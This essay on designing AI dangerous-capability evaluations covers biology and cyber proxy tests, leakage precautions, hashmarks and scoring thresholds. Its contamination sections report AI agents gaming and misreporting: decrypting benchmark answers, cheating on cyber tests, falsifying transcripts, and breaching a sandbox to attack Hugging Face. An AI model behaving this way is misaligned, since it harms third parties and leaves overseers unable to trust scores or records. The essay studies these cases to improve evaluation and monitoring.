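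In July, OpenAI described the AAV test as using 1,000 held-out variants and a computer with a graphics processor, but in September it described 1,100 variants and an ordinary processor. OpenAI reported the same score for GPT-5.6 Sol both times, so Sol and Astra may have taken slightly different tests.

Bio-Probe extends the approach from measurements to hypotheses. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it collected 21 private results from seven academics, who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The aim is to find out whether a model could help researchers decide which ideas are worth testing.

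Bio-Probe is much closer to ordinary scientific judgement than a multiple-choice quiz is, but it uses only 21 results. Someone who answered yes or no by tossing a coin would get between 6 and 15 right about 95% of the time, so only a large difference between two models would mean much. OpenAI treats the test as exploratory. More results would help, but they are hard to get and don't stay private for long, because academics generally want to publish. Once they do, the answers can end up in the next model's training data.

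### What it costs to keep a test harmless

All these tests use harmless proxy tasks, which makes them somewhat less realistic. The table includes two more tests from the GPT-6.2 report, as Turner quotes it. In EUREKA-Bench, another internal OpenAI test, the model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. A test by Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can complete on its own.

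| Test | What keeps it harmless | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SHP2 | The protein is an ordinary human one, and predicting how it behaves threatens nobody | Deciding what to design, since scientists have already chosen and made every variant |
| Coronavirus cell entry | The researchers added no new mutations to the viral proteins, and the laboratory viruses they used could not reproduce | Designing or altering a virus |
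| Phage–plasmid evolution | The viruses infect bacteria and not people | Human cells and human immunity |
| EUREKA-Bench | The problems are ordinary ones, such as predicting protein stability | Thinking of a threat, as opposed to a way of analysing data |
| Simulated laboratory | The organisms are benign and the work takes place only in simulation | Handling real equipment and samples |

OpenAI's argument for accepting these losses is that predicting SHP2 is a more constrained problem than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it may have limited ability at the Critical level. As with WMDP, a low score is some reassurance but a high one proves little. The reassurance assumes that an attacker would need the skill and that OpenAI gave the model good enough tools to show it. The first assumption is weaker if an attacker could make up for poor predictions by running many cheap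 experiments. OpenAI tried to meet the second in the phage–plasmid test by supplying specialised biological models as well as standard software.

EUREKA-Bench was a response to the lack of tests for open-ended scientific creativity, which OpenAI reasons could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. The benchmark scores the accuracy of the model's method against held-out results and grades its novelty separately. Novelty is a matter of judgement, so this part of the test loses some of the objectivity that OpenAI gained by using experimental data. In the laboratory simulation, the model had to modify the DNA of three organisms and check the results, with no guidance after the start. The project would take weeks in reality. The simulation assumed an advanced and well-equipped facility, so a good result would be more relevant to a well-funded group than to a novice working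 alone.

OpenAI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra without a proxy. According to its account, which Turner quotes, two leading experts in pandemic science used a helpful-only version of the model to look for sensitive ideas about existing and new threats. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the group. They concluded that the model was weak at open-ended threat ideation. This tests the bottleneck more directly than EUREKA-Bench, but OpenAI considers the specific findings too hazardous to publish, so outsiders have to rely on the opinion of two people. The proxy tests are less realistic, but OpenAI can describe their construction in enough detail for others to criticise it.

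### Software flaws newer than the model

Cybersecurity has a steady supply of new material because people keep finding flaws in software. After Astra got a perfect but probably inflated score on ExploitBench, OpenAI built an internal version of the test from newer flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that these were flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine disclosed between June and August 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* gives Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 30, at least a month before any of these flaws were disclosed.

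A test builder should still check when the first trace of each flaw became public, because programmers can fix a flaw in publicly visible code weeks before anyone formally announces it. Newer models may have been trained on data from after that date. OpenAI used the same test on GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the flaws are new to that model only if its training data also stops before they became public.

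The task is fairly safe because developers have already fixed the flaws, although anyone who hasn't updated their software remains exposed. It is also easier than a real attack on an up-to-date system, where the attacker would have to find the flaw first. But tests on real software can also turn up previously unknown flaws. During the internal test, Astra found two and used them in its attacks, and OpenAI had to start reporting them to the software's maintainers. Finding new flaws is stronger evidence of danger than the test was designed to collect.

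OpenAI came closer to a real attack with Sandbox Bench, which has 22 challenges based on software like that in its own internal systems. All but one involve flaws that were still undisclosed when OpenAI reported the results, so no model could have read about them. This also made the test hazardous, and OpenAI withheld the names of the affected software while it arranged for repairs. Anyone who builds a test from unknown flaws has to be ready to report them promptly, and must then expect that later models may have read about them.

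### A laboratory's own bugs

Tests of AI research need less disguise because they cover work the developer already does every day. OpenAI built its Internal Research Debugging Evaluation from 41 real bugs in its own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. According to the company's description, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model receives the code and logs from a failed experiment and has to identify the cause. The evaluation also includes six tasks based on problems that researchers found in real projects, either misbehaviour by an AI or a badly designed training environment. The model has to find the problem without any hint about what to look for.

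Another test, KernelGen 1P, uses OpenAI's own hardware. The model has to write a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing program, with the same output. There is probably little public advice about programming a company's private chip. OpenAI measures both the speed and the output, so the model can't pass with an answer that only sounds plausible. OpenAI does have to watch for cheating, such as doing the calculation on a different processor or fooling the timer.

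These tasks are realistic, but they cover only part of research. Every bug in the debugging test is one that somebody noticed and solved, so the set leaves out problems that OpenAI's researchers could not solve. Finding the cause of a failure is also different from deciding which experiment to run. A company that builds tests from its own history also risks contaminating them if it trains models on its internal code or records of its staff's work, because that data may contain the solutions. It has to exclude those episodes before training starts.

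### Two tests that OpenAI retired

A test can go wrong even if its data is private and its builders have thought carefully about shortcuts. In one retired biology test, OpenAI gave the model five candidate proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target protein, only one of which had worked in laboratory experiments. The data was proprietary and covered 43 targets. OpenAI chose candidates that closely resembled one another and had all been rated highly by AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, so a model couldn't simply pick the one with the best rating.

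The model was also supposed to work out how many candidates had succeeded. But a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name, and some interim versions of the model inferred from it that only one had. A random selection of one or more of the five proteins would be exactly right about 3% of the time, because there are 31 possible selections. A guesser who knew to pick only one would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI discovered the problem by reading records of the models' work, which people reviewing only the questions would not have seen.

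OpenAI has not said that the clue raised any published score, and Astra scored zero. That zero is puzzling, since a model that picked one protein at random should sometimes succeed. Perhaps Astra kept selecting several, or the marking required more than one correct choice. In either case, the score may reflect the rules of the test as much as the model's knowledge of proteins. A test builder can catch some of these problems by first running a simple program that picks one candidate at random. It also helps to give files and settings neutral names and, where the data allows, to vary the number of right answers.

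The other retired test had a flaw in its answer key. In each of its 550 tasks, OpenAI gave the model a random sequence of 3,000 DNA letters and had it design stretches of DNA that would attach strongly to proteins that control genes. OpenAI compared the results with those of Ledidi, a free design program. To judge how strongly the DNA would attach, OpenAI treated predictions from another AI model, BPNet, as the truth, without anyone making the DNA and measuring it.

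BPNet's prediction for a sequence x can be written as

s(x) = b(x) + e(x)

where b is how strongly the DNA really attaches and e is BPNet's error. A designer that looks for the highest s will find some sequences with a high b and others for which BPNet is simply too optimistic. The harder it searches, the more it can benefit from those errors. OpenAI expected that it would become increasingly difficult to tell whether a model was getting better at biology or was reproducing BPNet's mistakes. It decided to put its effort into tests based on laboratory measurements.

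Using stored measurements solves the problem of the answer key but narrows the test. BPNet can score any sequence a model invents, whereas stored measurements cover only the variants and pairings that somebody has already tried. In the three replacement tests, the model predicts what existing proteins and viruses do but never designs a new one, even though design is the bottleneck the tests represent. To score new designs experimentally, OpenAI would have to make and test them in a laboratory. That would be slow and expensive, and with dangerous designs it would create the hazard that proxy tasks exist to avoid.

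## Keeping questions and answers from leaking

Using a test built from unpublished material exposes it. Scientists and engineers handle the files, the makers show examples to readers, and the questions pass through a developer's computers every time a model answers them. A model with the right tools may also search for the answers.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by which remedy fails to prevent it. A model may have trained on the question itself, on the document the question came from, on later news of the outcome, or on so many similar questions that it can answer from the pattern. It may also find the answer during the test. Keeping a test secret prevents only training on the question itself. Test makers can deal with published sources and known outcomes when they choose their material, but they also have to guard the test while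 people use it.

| Route | Precaution | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published examples | Show only retired questions, or ones written for display | Readers can't tell whether the examples are typical | Models do much better on the examples than on similar unpublished questions |
| Staff and contractors | Give each person only the part they need, and record who opens which file | Slower work, and fewer people who might notice a mistake | Wording from the test turns up elsewhere |
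| Logs at a developer's service | Get a written promise not to keep the questions or train on them | Negotiation, and some models that nobody can safely test | Test questions appear in stored records after the agreed deletion date |
| Reuse in training | Put a marker string in every file, and search the training data for it | Every developer has to cooperate | A model can finish a question from its first few words |
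| A model with tools | Isolate the test environment, and review what the model did | Reviewing time, and scores that may understate ability | A correct answer with no work behind it |

### Examples and people

Publishing an example reveals the question format as well as the answer. Anyone who knows the format can write thousands of similar questions, and a model trained on them may learn the pattern without learning the biology. Angulo and colleagues suggest checking for this by altering the questions in ways that shouldn't matter, such as using new names, changing the numbers or adding an irrelevant clause. The evaluator chooses the changes before scoring, then reports scores on both the original and altered questions. A drop larger than chance would explain suggests that the model was relying on the pattern.

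The risk from people grows with the number of organisations that hold the test. If each has a chance p of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak from k holders within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(kt)

If, for illustration, each of five holders independently had a 3% chance of leaking the test in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 14% in one year and 37% over three. A test maker can reduce the number of holders by running the test itself, though it then needs access to the model. Access controls lower each holder's chance of a leak. The people who run the model need the questions but seldom the answer key, and a specialist who checks one question needn't see the rest. The test maker can also word a few questions differently for each holder so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source.

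### Logs and training data

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) treats a question as leaked to all of a developer's models the first time anyone sends it to the developer's online service, unless the developer guarantees not to train on what it receives. It also treats any model trained on a contaminated model's output as contaminated. It advises evaluators to refuse to test without a guarantee or, as a stopgap, to use cheap single-use questions and accept a rougher estimate. At the time, OpenAI offered a guarantee for some uses of its service, and Google offered none for its chatbot Bard. An evaluator now has to read the current contract, including its terms on how long the developer keeps logs and who can open them.

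A developer that would benefit from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities could use the questions to train its model to refuse them or get them wrong. Jacovi and colleagues assumed that every developer wants clean test data, which may not hold for these tests.

A developer that writes its own test can leak it internally. Records of a test run contain the questions, the model's answers and often the marks. Another team could easily mistake these records for useful training data, so the company should store them separately and label them.

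A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random sequence of characters that a test's maker puts in every file of the test. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it must have trained on text that included it, though that text could have been an article about the test. The method fails if a developer doesn't filter or if somebody copies a question without the marker. BIG-bench, a large public collection of language tasks, included a marker, but Jacovi and colleagues note that OpenAI still found the collection too compromised to use. Searching for the wording of the questions catches copies without the marker, but whoever runs the search needs access to the questions.

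### Hashmarks

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed a way to publish a test's questions while keeping the answers unreadable. It relies on a one-way function, which turns any text into a string of characters called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the text. Websites use such functions to check passwords without storing them. A hashmark takes four steps:

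1. Each expert writes questions and answers, puts each answer through the function together with its question, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they are confident about, hash their answers in the same way and return the hashes.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes differ.
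4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes. Anyone testing a model hashes its answer and looks for a match.

The auditor can check that the experts agree without ever receiving a readable answer, so an employee there has no answer key to copy. For a harmless example, take this question:

> Which chemical element has the atomic number 74? Give its English name in lower case.

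Suppose the answer to a question is "tungsten", and the question followed by "tungsten" gives the hash 9c41e7 (invented here, and much shorter than a real one). The auditor publishes the question and the hash. If a model answers "tungsten", the grader's computer produces the same hash and marks the answer correct. If it answers "titanium", the computer produces an unrelated hash, and the grader learns only that "titanium" is wrong. "Wolfram", another name for the same metal, would also fail, as would "Tungsten" with a capital letter, so each question needs a single exact answer.

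A grader who doesn't know the answer could still find it by trying all 118 known elements. With N possible answers, t seconds for each hash and c processor cores, the search takes at most about

N × t / c

seconds. Bricman therefore recommends a deliberately slow function, and gives settings at which one core of an ordinary 2023 processor manages about one hash a minute. The table compares this with a fast function, assuming for illustration that an attacker can try a billion answers a second.

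| Kind of answer | Possible answers | Longest search, fast function | Longest search, slow function on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | Instant | 2 minutes |
| A chemical element | 118 | Instant | 2 hours |
| Which of ten statements are true | 1,024 | Instant | 17 hours |
| A name from a list of 100,000 | 100,000 | Instant | 69 days |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 209 billion | 3.5 minutes | 400,000 years |

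On these figures, the slow function makes each guess 60 billion times slower. It still doesn't protect a question with few possible answers, because an attacker with 1,000 cores could get through the list of 100,000 names in 100 minutes. It also slows down honest users, who would need about 33 hours on one core to check ten attempts at each of 200 questions. Separately, hashing the question along with the answer stops an attacker from preparing one table of hashes for common answers and using it on every question.

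Language models make guessing easier because they can rank the most likely answers first. If the right name is among a model's 100 best guesses, a search on one core takes at most 100 minutes instead of 69 days, and the attacker can use the hash to confirm which guess is right. An attacker who couldn't tell the right guess from the other 99 learns something from this, although Bricman replies that a model that can narrow the answer down this far already has some of the knowledge. A server that keeps the answers hidden can limit the number of guesses, which a published hash can't do, but Jacovi and colleagues found that such servers are expensive to maintain and often get discontinued.

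The questions stay readable too, and may draw attention to a dangerous subject. Bricman suggests mixing in less sensitive ones, but if only a tenth of the questions were high-stakes, a model could miss every high-stakes question and still score 90%. The protocol also can't stop a developer from lying about its score. The protocol's biggest limitation for testing dangerous capabilities is probably that it requires exact answers. It would work for a question whose answer is the standard name of an obscure chemical, but not for a test like TroubleshootingBench, where two scientists could describe the same repair in different words.

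### Models that look for the answers

Hashing does not stop a model from finding the answer elsewhere. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that every public test in the study leaked to some degree to AI agents that search the web. In the worst case, the agents could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of a set of medical questions. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the evaluation company Scale AI also caught models looking up answers.

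Even if a private test's answers are not on the web, they may be in the test environment. CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests AI models, discovered that agents had found the solution to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file, where somebody had left it by mistake. Searching the training data would not reveal this kind of leak.

The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computer on which the model can run commands without reaching anything the task doesn't require. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a policy, adopted in late 2025, of running coding tests offline but letting models install software and visit approved sites in cyber tests. CAISI had seen models use the internet legitimately, for instance to read documentation. Cutting off internet access makes cheating harder, but the test may then understate what a model could do for an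 attacker who is online.

Encryption protects test data less well if the key is public. Jacovi and colleagues recommended encryption in 2023 to keep test data away from web crawlers that collect training data, and the key can be published with the file for that purpose. BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, encrypted its answers with a key that was in public code. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, found the key and decrypted all 1,266 answers. Stronger encryption would not have helped, because the model had the key.

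Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions of various kinds in the multi-agent version of the test. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight of them right, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic's first check of the single-agent results had missed three cases, so one pass through the records may not find every case.

These records, called transcripts, list a model's actions and often its reasoning. CAISI has several AI reviewers read them, then has people check what the reviewers flag. The reviewers were more reliable when they knew the intended solution, so the answer key has to be shared with one more system. Asking the model whether it cheated can't replace reading the transcripts. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that every model tested sometimes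 tried to cheat in cyber tests. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

Angulo and colleagues conclude that a test's maker can't certify that the test is safe from this kind of leak. A model may find the answers in one run and not in another, so the evaluator has to record with each score whether it did.

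### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the public test of attacks on software, on several models with fewer safeguards than its products have. It intended the agents to work alone and offline, except for access to a shared internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents exploited flaws in this service to leave one another messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CAISI's policy also allowed models to install software during cyber tests, so this kind of access was not unusual.

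Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

Early reports suggested that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Fortune (2026) wrote that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for them, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described Hugging Face as hosting the answers. In August, OpenAI still called attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. METR, publishing the same day, concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answer keys.

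Both organisations report a fact that favours METR's reading. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a secret string called a flag, and the agents had worked out from the test's public code how to compute the flags. Many kept going because they had read that the scorer also checked whether an agent had used the intended flaw. According to METR, they hoped that other people's test runs on Hugging Face would show how this check worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check, so an agent could have passed without solving the task by submitting the computed flag, and the attack could not have raised its score.

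OpenAI's account is closer to METR's than it first appears, because it also describes the agents' efforts to get past the scorer. Its phrase about looking up solutions may also cover the earlier searches as well as the attack. METR's conclusion has limits, since its investigators relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand long transcripts. But it explains better than OpenAI's account why agents that already had the flags went on to attack another company.

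If METR is right, hiding the answer key would not have prevented the attack. An evaluator also has to protect the scorer by running it where the model can't reach it and changing any secret values that someone could compute from public code. Keeping the scoring method secret would make the agents' task harder, but it would also stop outsiders from finding scoring mistakes.

Broken tasks were another cause. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Similarly, when AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems and set off a security alert. Checking that every task can be solved is therefore useful for security as well as for fair scores.

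OpenAI has since built more isolated sandboxes and now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models during all tests with tools. It believes, in hindsight, that its current monitor would have issued an alert more than a day before the break-in, but AISI's results suggest that reasoning alone is an unreliable guide. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so evaluators also need records that the model can't alter, such as network logs from outside the sandbox.

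OpenAI also found that its product's normal instructions and software could make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer. But evaluators often remove safeguards to see everything a model can do, so tests need stronger isolation than ordinary use. OpenAI says the work came at "significant cost and delays" to its research.

Models can also leak a test themselves. During the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. In a separate case that Transformer describes, an unreleased OpenAI model disobeyed an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them online.

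### Replacing questions

Since any of these precautions can fail, a test maker should plan to replace questions before a leak is proven. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) describes a method that automatically writes new questions about facts that have changed since a model's training cutoff. But Jacovi and colleagues point out that new material stays unseen only until developers train newer models. Also, no program can easily generate a virologist's unwritten know-how.

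The maker of a test can commission more questions from specialists than it needs and keep some in reserve. At each major release, it retires some of the old questions, adds some from the reserve, and compares the model's scores on the two groups for signs of a leak. If anyone discovers a leak or sends the test through a service without a guarantee, the maker should replace the exposed questions immediately.

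The comparison needs a lot of questions. Suppose a model gets 60% on 100 old questions and 50% on 100 equally difficult new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.07

so the gap of 10 points is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. It would take roughly 200 questions in each group for the same gap to reach two standard errors. The test that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific has only 60 questions, so a comparison on that scale would reveal only a very large leak. WMDP cost about $50 a question, which would put 200 replacements at $10,000, and troubleshooting questions from experienced scientists probably cost far more.

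## Scoring the model and setting a danger threshold

Two teams can give the same questions to the same model and get quite different scores, depending on which version of the model they test, what software it can use, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. The evaluator also has to decide what score would be worrying. On one of GPT-6 Astra's four High-level biology tests, whether the model passed the threshold depends entirely on how OpenAI counted refusals.

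### Which version of the model

A developer can stop dangerous answers by training the model to refuse and by running separate filters on what users send and what the model writes. Evaluators can switch the filters off, but refusals are trained into the model, so avoiding them takes a helpful-only version. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one task was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening systems of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The safeguarded version of Sol refused outright, while the helpful-only version set a new record.

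A helpful-only version is trained differently, so it may differ from the ordinary version in more than its willingness to answer. Astra's helpful-only version did slightly better than the ordinary one on OpenAI's coronavirus and phage–plasmid tests but worse on SHP2 (0.35 versus 0.40). To find out the most a model can do, it makes sense to run both and use the better result.

Developers also keep changing a model while outsiders test it. SecureBio (2026) had a week in April to test two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The later one scored 53.2% on World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about very rare specialist knowledge. In its report on Sol, SecureBio gives that model a score of 68%, about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. The six-point difference between the two GPT-5.5 scores could come from a later version or a different set-up, so a model's name alone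 is not enough to identify what somebody tested.

### Tools, time and attempts

For the AAV test, which involves a gene-therapy virus, OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 measured examples, another AI model's numerical descriptions of the proteins, a computer running Python, and web search. Without these, a low score might only have meant that Astra couldn't do heavy calculations unaided.

Time limits can also hold a model back. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises an Anthropic test that involves modelling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The reviewers price the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimate that the humans had two to ten times the resources.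 Those prices alone would give a ratio of 6 to 15, so the estimate presumably also includes the cost of the processor. The reviewers ask Anthropic to raise the limit or show how the score changes with more computing. Showing how the score changes would be especially useful, because a score that is still rising when the budget runs out is probably too low.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

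1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Counting the best of several attempts is reasonable in a hacking test, because an attacker can see at once which attack worked. It is less reasonable for laboratory advice, where someone could spend weeks finding out that an answer was wrong. SecureBio therefore averages at least ten runs for its knowledge tests. OpenAI seems to average too, since Astra's score of 41.36% on the 108 ProtocolQA questions does not match a whole number of correct answers in one run. It does match 134 correct answers out of 324, the total number of questions in three runs.

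Repeating a test averages out random variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as 52.0% ± 0.3%. That margin can only reflect variation between runs, because with 322 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 2.8 points.

OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on ability, since different prompts, further training, longer runs or better software might bring out more. Anthropic, for example, admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before answering or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six,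 so that staff would not have to rush this work. But a score is not a lower bound if contamination or cheating has pushed it above the model's real ability, as probably happened with Astra on ExploitBench.

### Where the thresholds come from

For three of its four High-level tests, OpenAI sets the threshold at the score of the 80th-percentile expert, who did better than about four-fifths of the group. This method has the advantage that real people achieved the score on the same kind of question, but the choice of percentile is still a convention. For the VCT, OpenAI took the 78th percentile, 30.8%, and rounded it to 31%. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's earlier model o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities. Someone who wanted a model to match nearly every expert before raising the alarm could have set the threshold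 well above 31%.

For the Gryphon set, OpenAI uses the experts' consensus score of 80%. Pooling answers hides individual mistakes. Suppose each expert independently has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority of five experts will be right 68% of the time, and the majority of fifteen will be right 79% of the time, although the members of the larger group know no more. OpenAI doesn't say how many experts produced the 80% score, so it is hard to tell how far that score exceeds what one good specialist would get. With a higher threshold, the developer also gets its warning later.

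For the Critical level, OpenAI relied mostly on opinion. Collecting human scores would be expensive because each expert would probably have to build a statistical model to make the predictions. OpenAI instead surveyed 14 outside experts and held internal discussions to set thresholds for the three new tests. It says setting them was difficult, calls them preliminary and expects to change them. Specialists answering a survey can consider what a threatening ability would look like, but none of them can have seen what an attacker could do with a model that scores 0.60 on SHP2.

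A simple computer method can provide another reference point. OpenAI based the phage–plasmid threshold partly on its forecast from recurring mutations. On the AAV test, a method based on a free protein model scores 0.288, and OpenAI set the threshold at 0.600. For its retired DNA-design test, OpenAI required the model to beat the free program Ledidi 90% of the time, and Astra beat it 11.27% of the time. OpenAI reasoned that anyone can already use Ledidi, so only a high win rate would suggest a real change in ability. Beating a simple method shows that a model adds something to existing tools, but someone still has to judge how much would be dangerous.

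The table gives OpenAI's figures for Astra. In the last column of scores, refusals count as correct on the High-level tests, and the Critical-level results come from the helpful-only version.

| Test | Threshold | Who or what it is based on | Astra | Adjusted or helpful-only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High level** | | | | | |
| VCT (322 questions) | 31% | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.78% | 63.11% | Above |
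| ProtocolQA, short answers (108) | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% | Below |
| Gryphon set (60) | 80% | Consensus of experts, number not given | 63.33% | 90.00% | Above only when adjusted |
| TroubleshootingBench (156) | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.44% | 63.46% | Above |
| **Critical level** | | | | | |
| AAV (rank correlation) | 0.600 | Internal and external experts, number not given | 0.528 | Not given | Below |
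| SHP2 (R²) | 0.60 | Survey of 14 experts and internal discussion | 0.40 | 0.35 | Below |
| Coronavirus cell entry (composite score) | 0.75 | Survey of 14 experts and internal discussion | 0.42 | 0.45 | Below |
| Phage–plasmid evolution (penalty, lower is better) | 9.40 | Survey of 14 experts, internal discussion and a simple forecast | 13.13 | 12.58 | Not reached |

Astra came closest to a Critical-level threshold on the AAV test, where a rank correlation of 1 would mean it had ordered every variant correctly. It scored 0.528 on 1,100 variants, with a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.57, so chance in the selection of variants is unlikely to explain why it fell short. Better tools might still close the gap. The phage–plasmid result was much further from its threshold. To reach it, Astra's helpful-only version would have to assign about 24 times (e^(12.58 − 9.40)) as much probability to the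 mutations that occurred, if the penalty is an average per mutation and uses natural logarithms.

Astra scored 0.40 on SHP2, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.30, and two more gains of that size would reach 0.60. It scored about the same as Sol on the AAV and coronavirus tests. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology therefore looks reasonable for the skills OpenAI tested, but it depends on the survey's thresholds being roughly right.

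### Refusals and the Gryphon set

If we treat Astra's two scores on the Gryphon set as coming from one run through 60 questions, Astra answered 38 correctly, got 6 wrong, and refused or only partly answered 16. An evaluator can count those 16 as wrong, count them as right, or leave them out.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 38/60 | 63% | 51% to 74% |
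| Leave out, as SecureBio does | 38/44 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Count as right, as OpenAI does | 54/60 | 90% | 80% to 95% |

The intervals show how much the score might vary with a different selection of similar questions. They use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual textbook one for small samples and for scores near 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 60, the result is 0.876 ± 0.077, or 79.9% to 95.3%. The lower end is just below the 80% threshold. The simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 82% to 98%, which would put Astra clearly above the threshold. The result is borderline because the conclusion depends on which formula is used.

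None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting refusals as wrong treats unwillingness as inability. Leaving them out can mislead because it assumes that the model would have done equally well on the refused questions. Anthropic's Opus 4, for example, refused more than 90% of SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens, yet it outscored GPT-5.5 on the few questions it answered. Those questions may have been easier.

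Counting refusals as right gives what OpenAI calls a conservative upper bound, but it applies only to that run, because a better set-up could still turn some of the six wrong answers into right ones. This scoring method also makes a more cautious model look more capable, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI says Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the High-level tests, and attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. Adjusted scores are therefore a poor way to compare models that refuse at different rates.

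Even deciding what counts as a refusal can be hard. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes output a refusal followed by much of the answer as a "safer" alternative. In one protein-design task, every run included a refusal statement, but the model still earned marks. SecureBio's corrected score excludes such runs, which discards evidence of the model's ability.

On the Gryphon set, Astra was ten correct answers short of the threshold of 48 out of 60, but it had refused 16 questions. Guessing among the four options would have given it about four more correct answers. If it had answered the refused questions at the success rate it achieved on the others, it would have got about 14 more. Astra would probably have reached the threshold unless the refused questions were much harder for it, which is possible because the most sensitive questions may also be the most specialised.

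OpenAI can't tell from these figures whether Astra beats the experts' consensus. A cautious developer should give more weight to the possibility that it does, since wrongly clearing a dangerous model is usually worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High fits this reasoning. That decision also doesn't depend on the Gryphon set, because Astra passed the VCT and TroubleshootingBench thresholds even with refusals counted as wrong. OpenAI could test directly whether Astra beats the consensus by giving the 16 questions to the helpful-only version and marking its answers.

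### How firm an expert baseline is

The expert scores are also uncertain. If a group of n experts is a random sample of their profession, the chance that all of them fall below the profession's true 80th percentile is 0.8^n. That is 7% for the 12 scientists who took TroubleshootingBench, 1.4% for the 19 who took ProtocolQA and almost zero for the 36 virologists. With 12 experts, a confidence interval of about 91% for the true 80th percentile stretches from the seventh-lowest score to the highest.

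How many points this amounts to depends on how much the experts' scores vary. If, for illustration, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the 80th percentile is about 4.1 points with 12 experts, 3.3 with 19 and 2.4 with 36.

ProtocolQA is the only High-level test on which Astra scored below the threshold, and the margin is small relative to the uncertainty. Astra's adjusted score is 8.6 points below the 54% threshold. The standard error is about 4.8 points for Astra's score on 108 questions and 3.3 points for the experts' score, which combine to 5.8, so the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. On the VCT, Astra's unadjusted score is nearly seven standard errors above the threshold. These estimates are rough because they treat the two errors as independent, although the experts and the model answered related questions.

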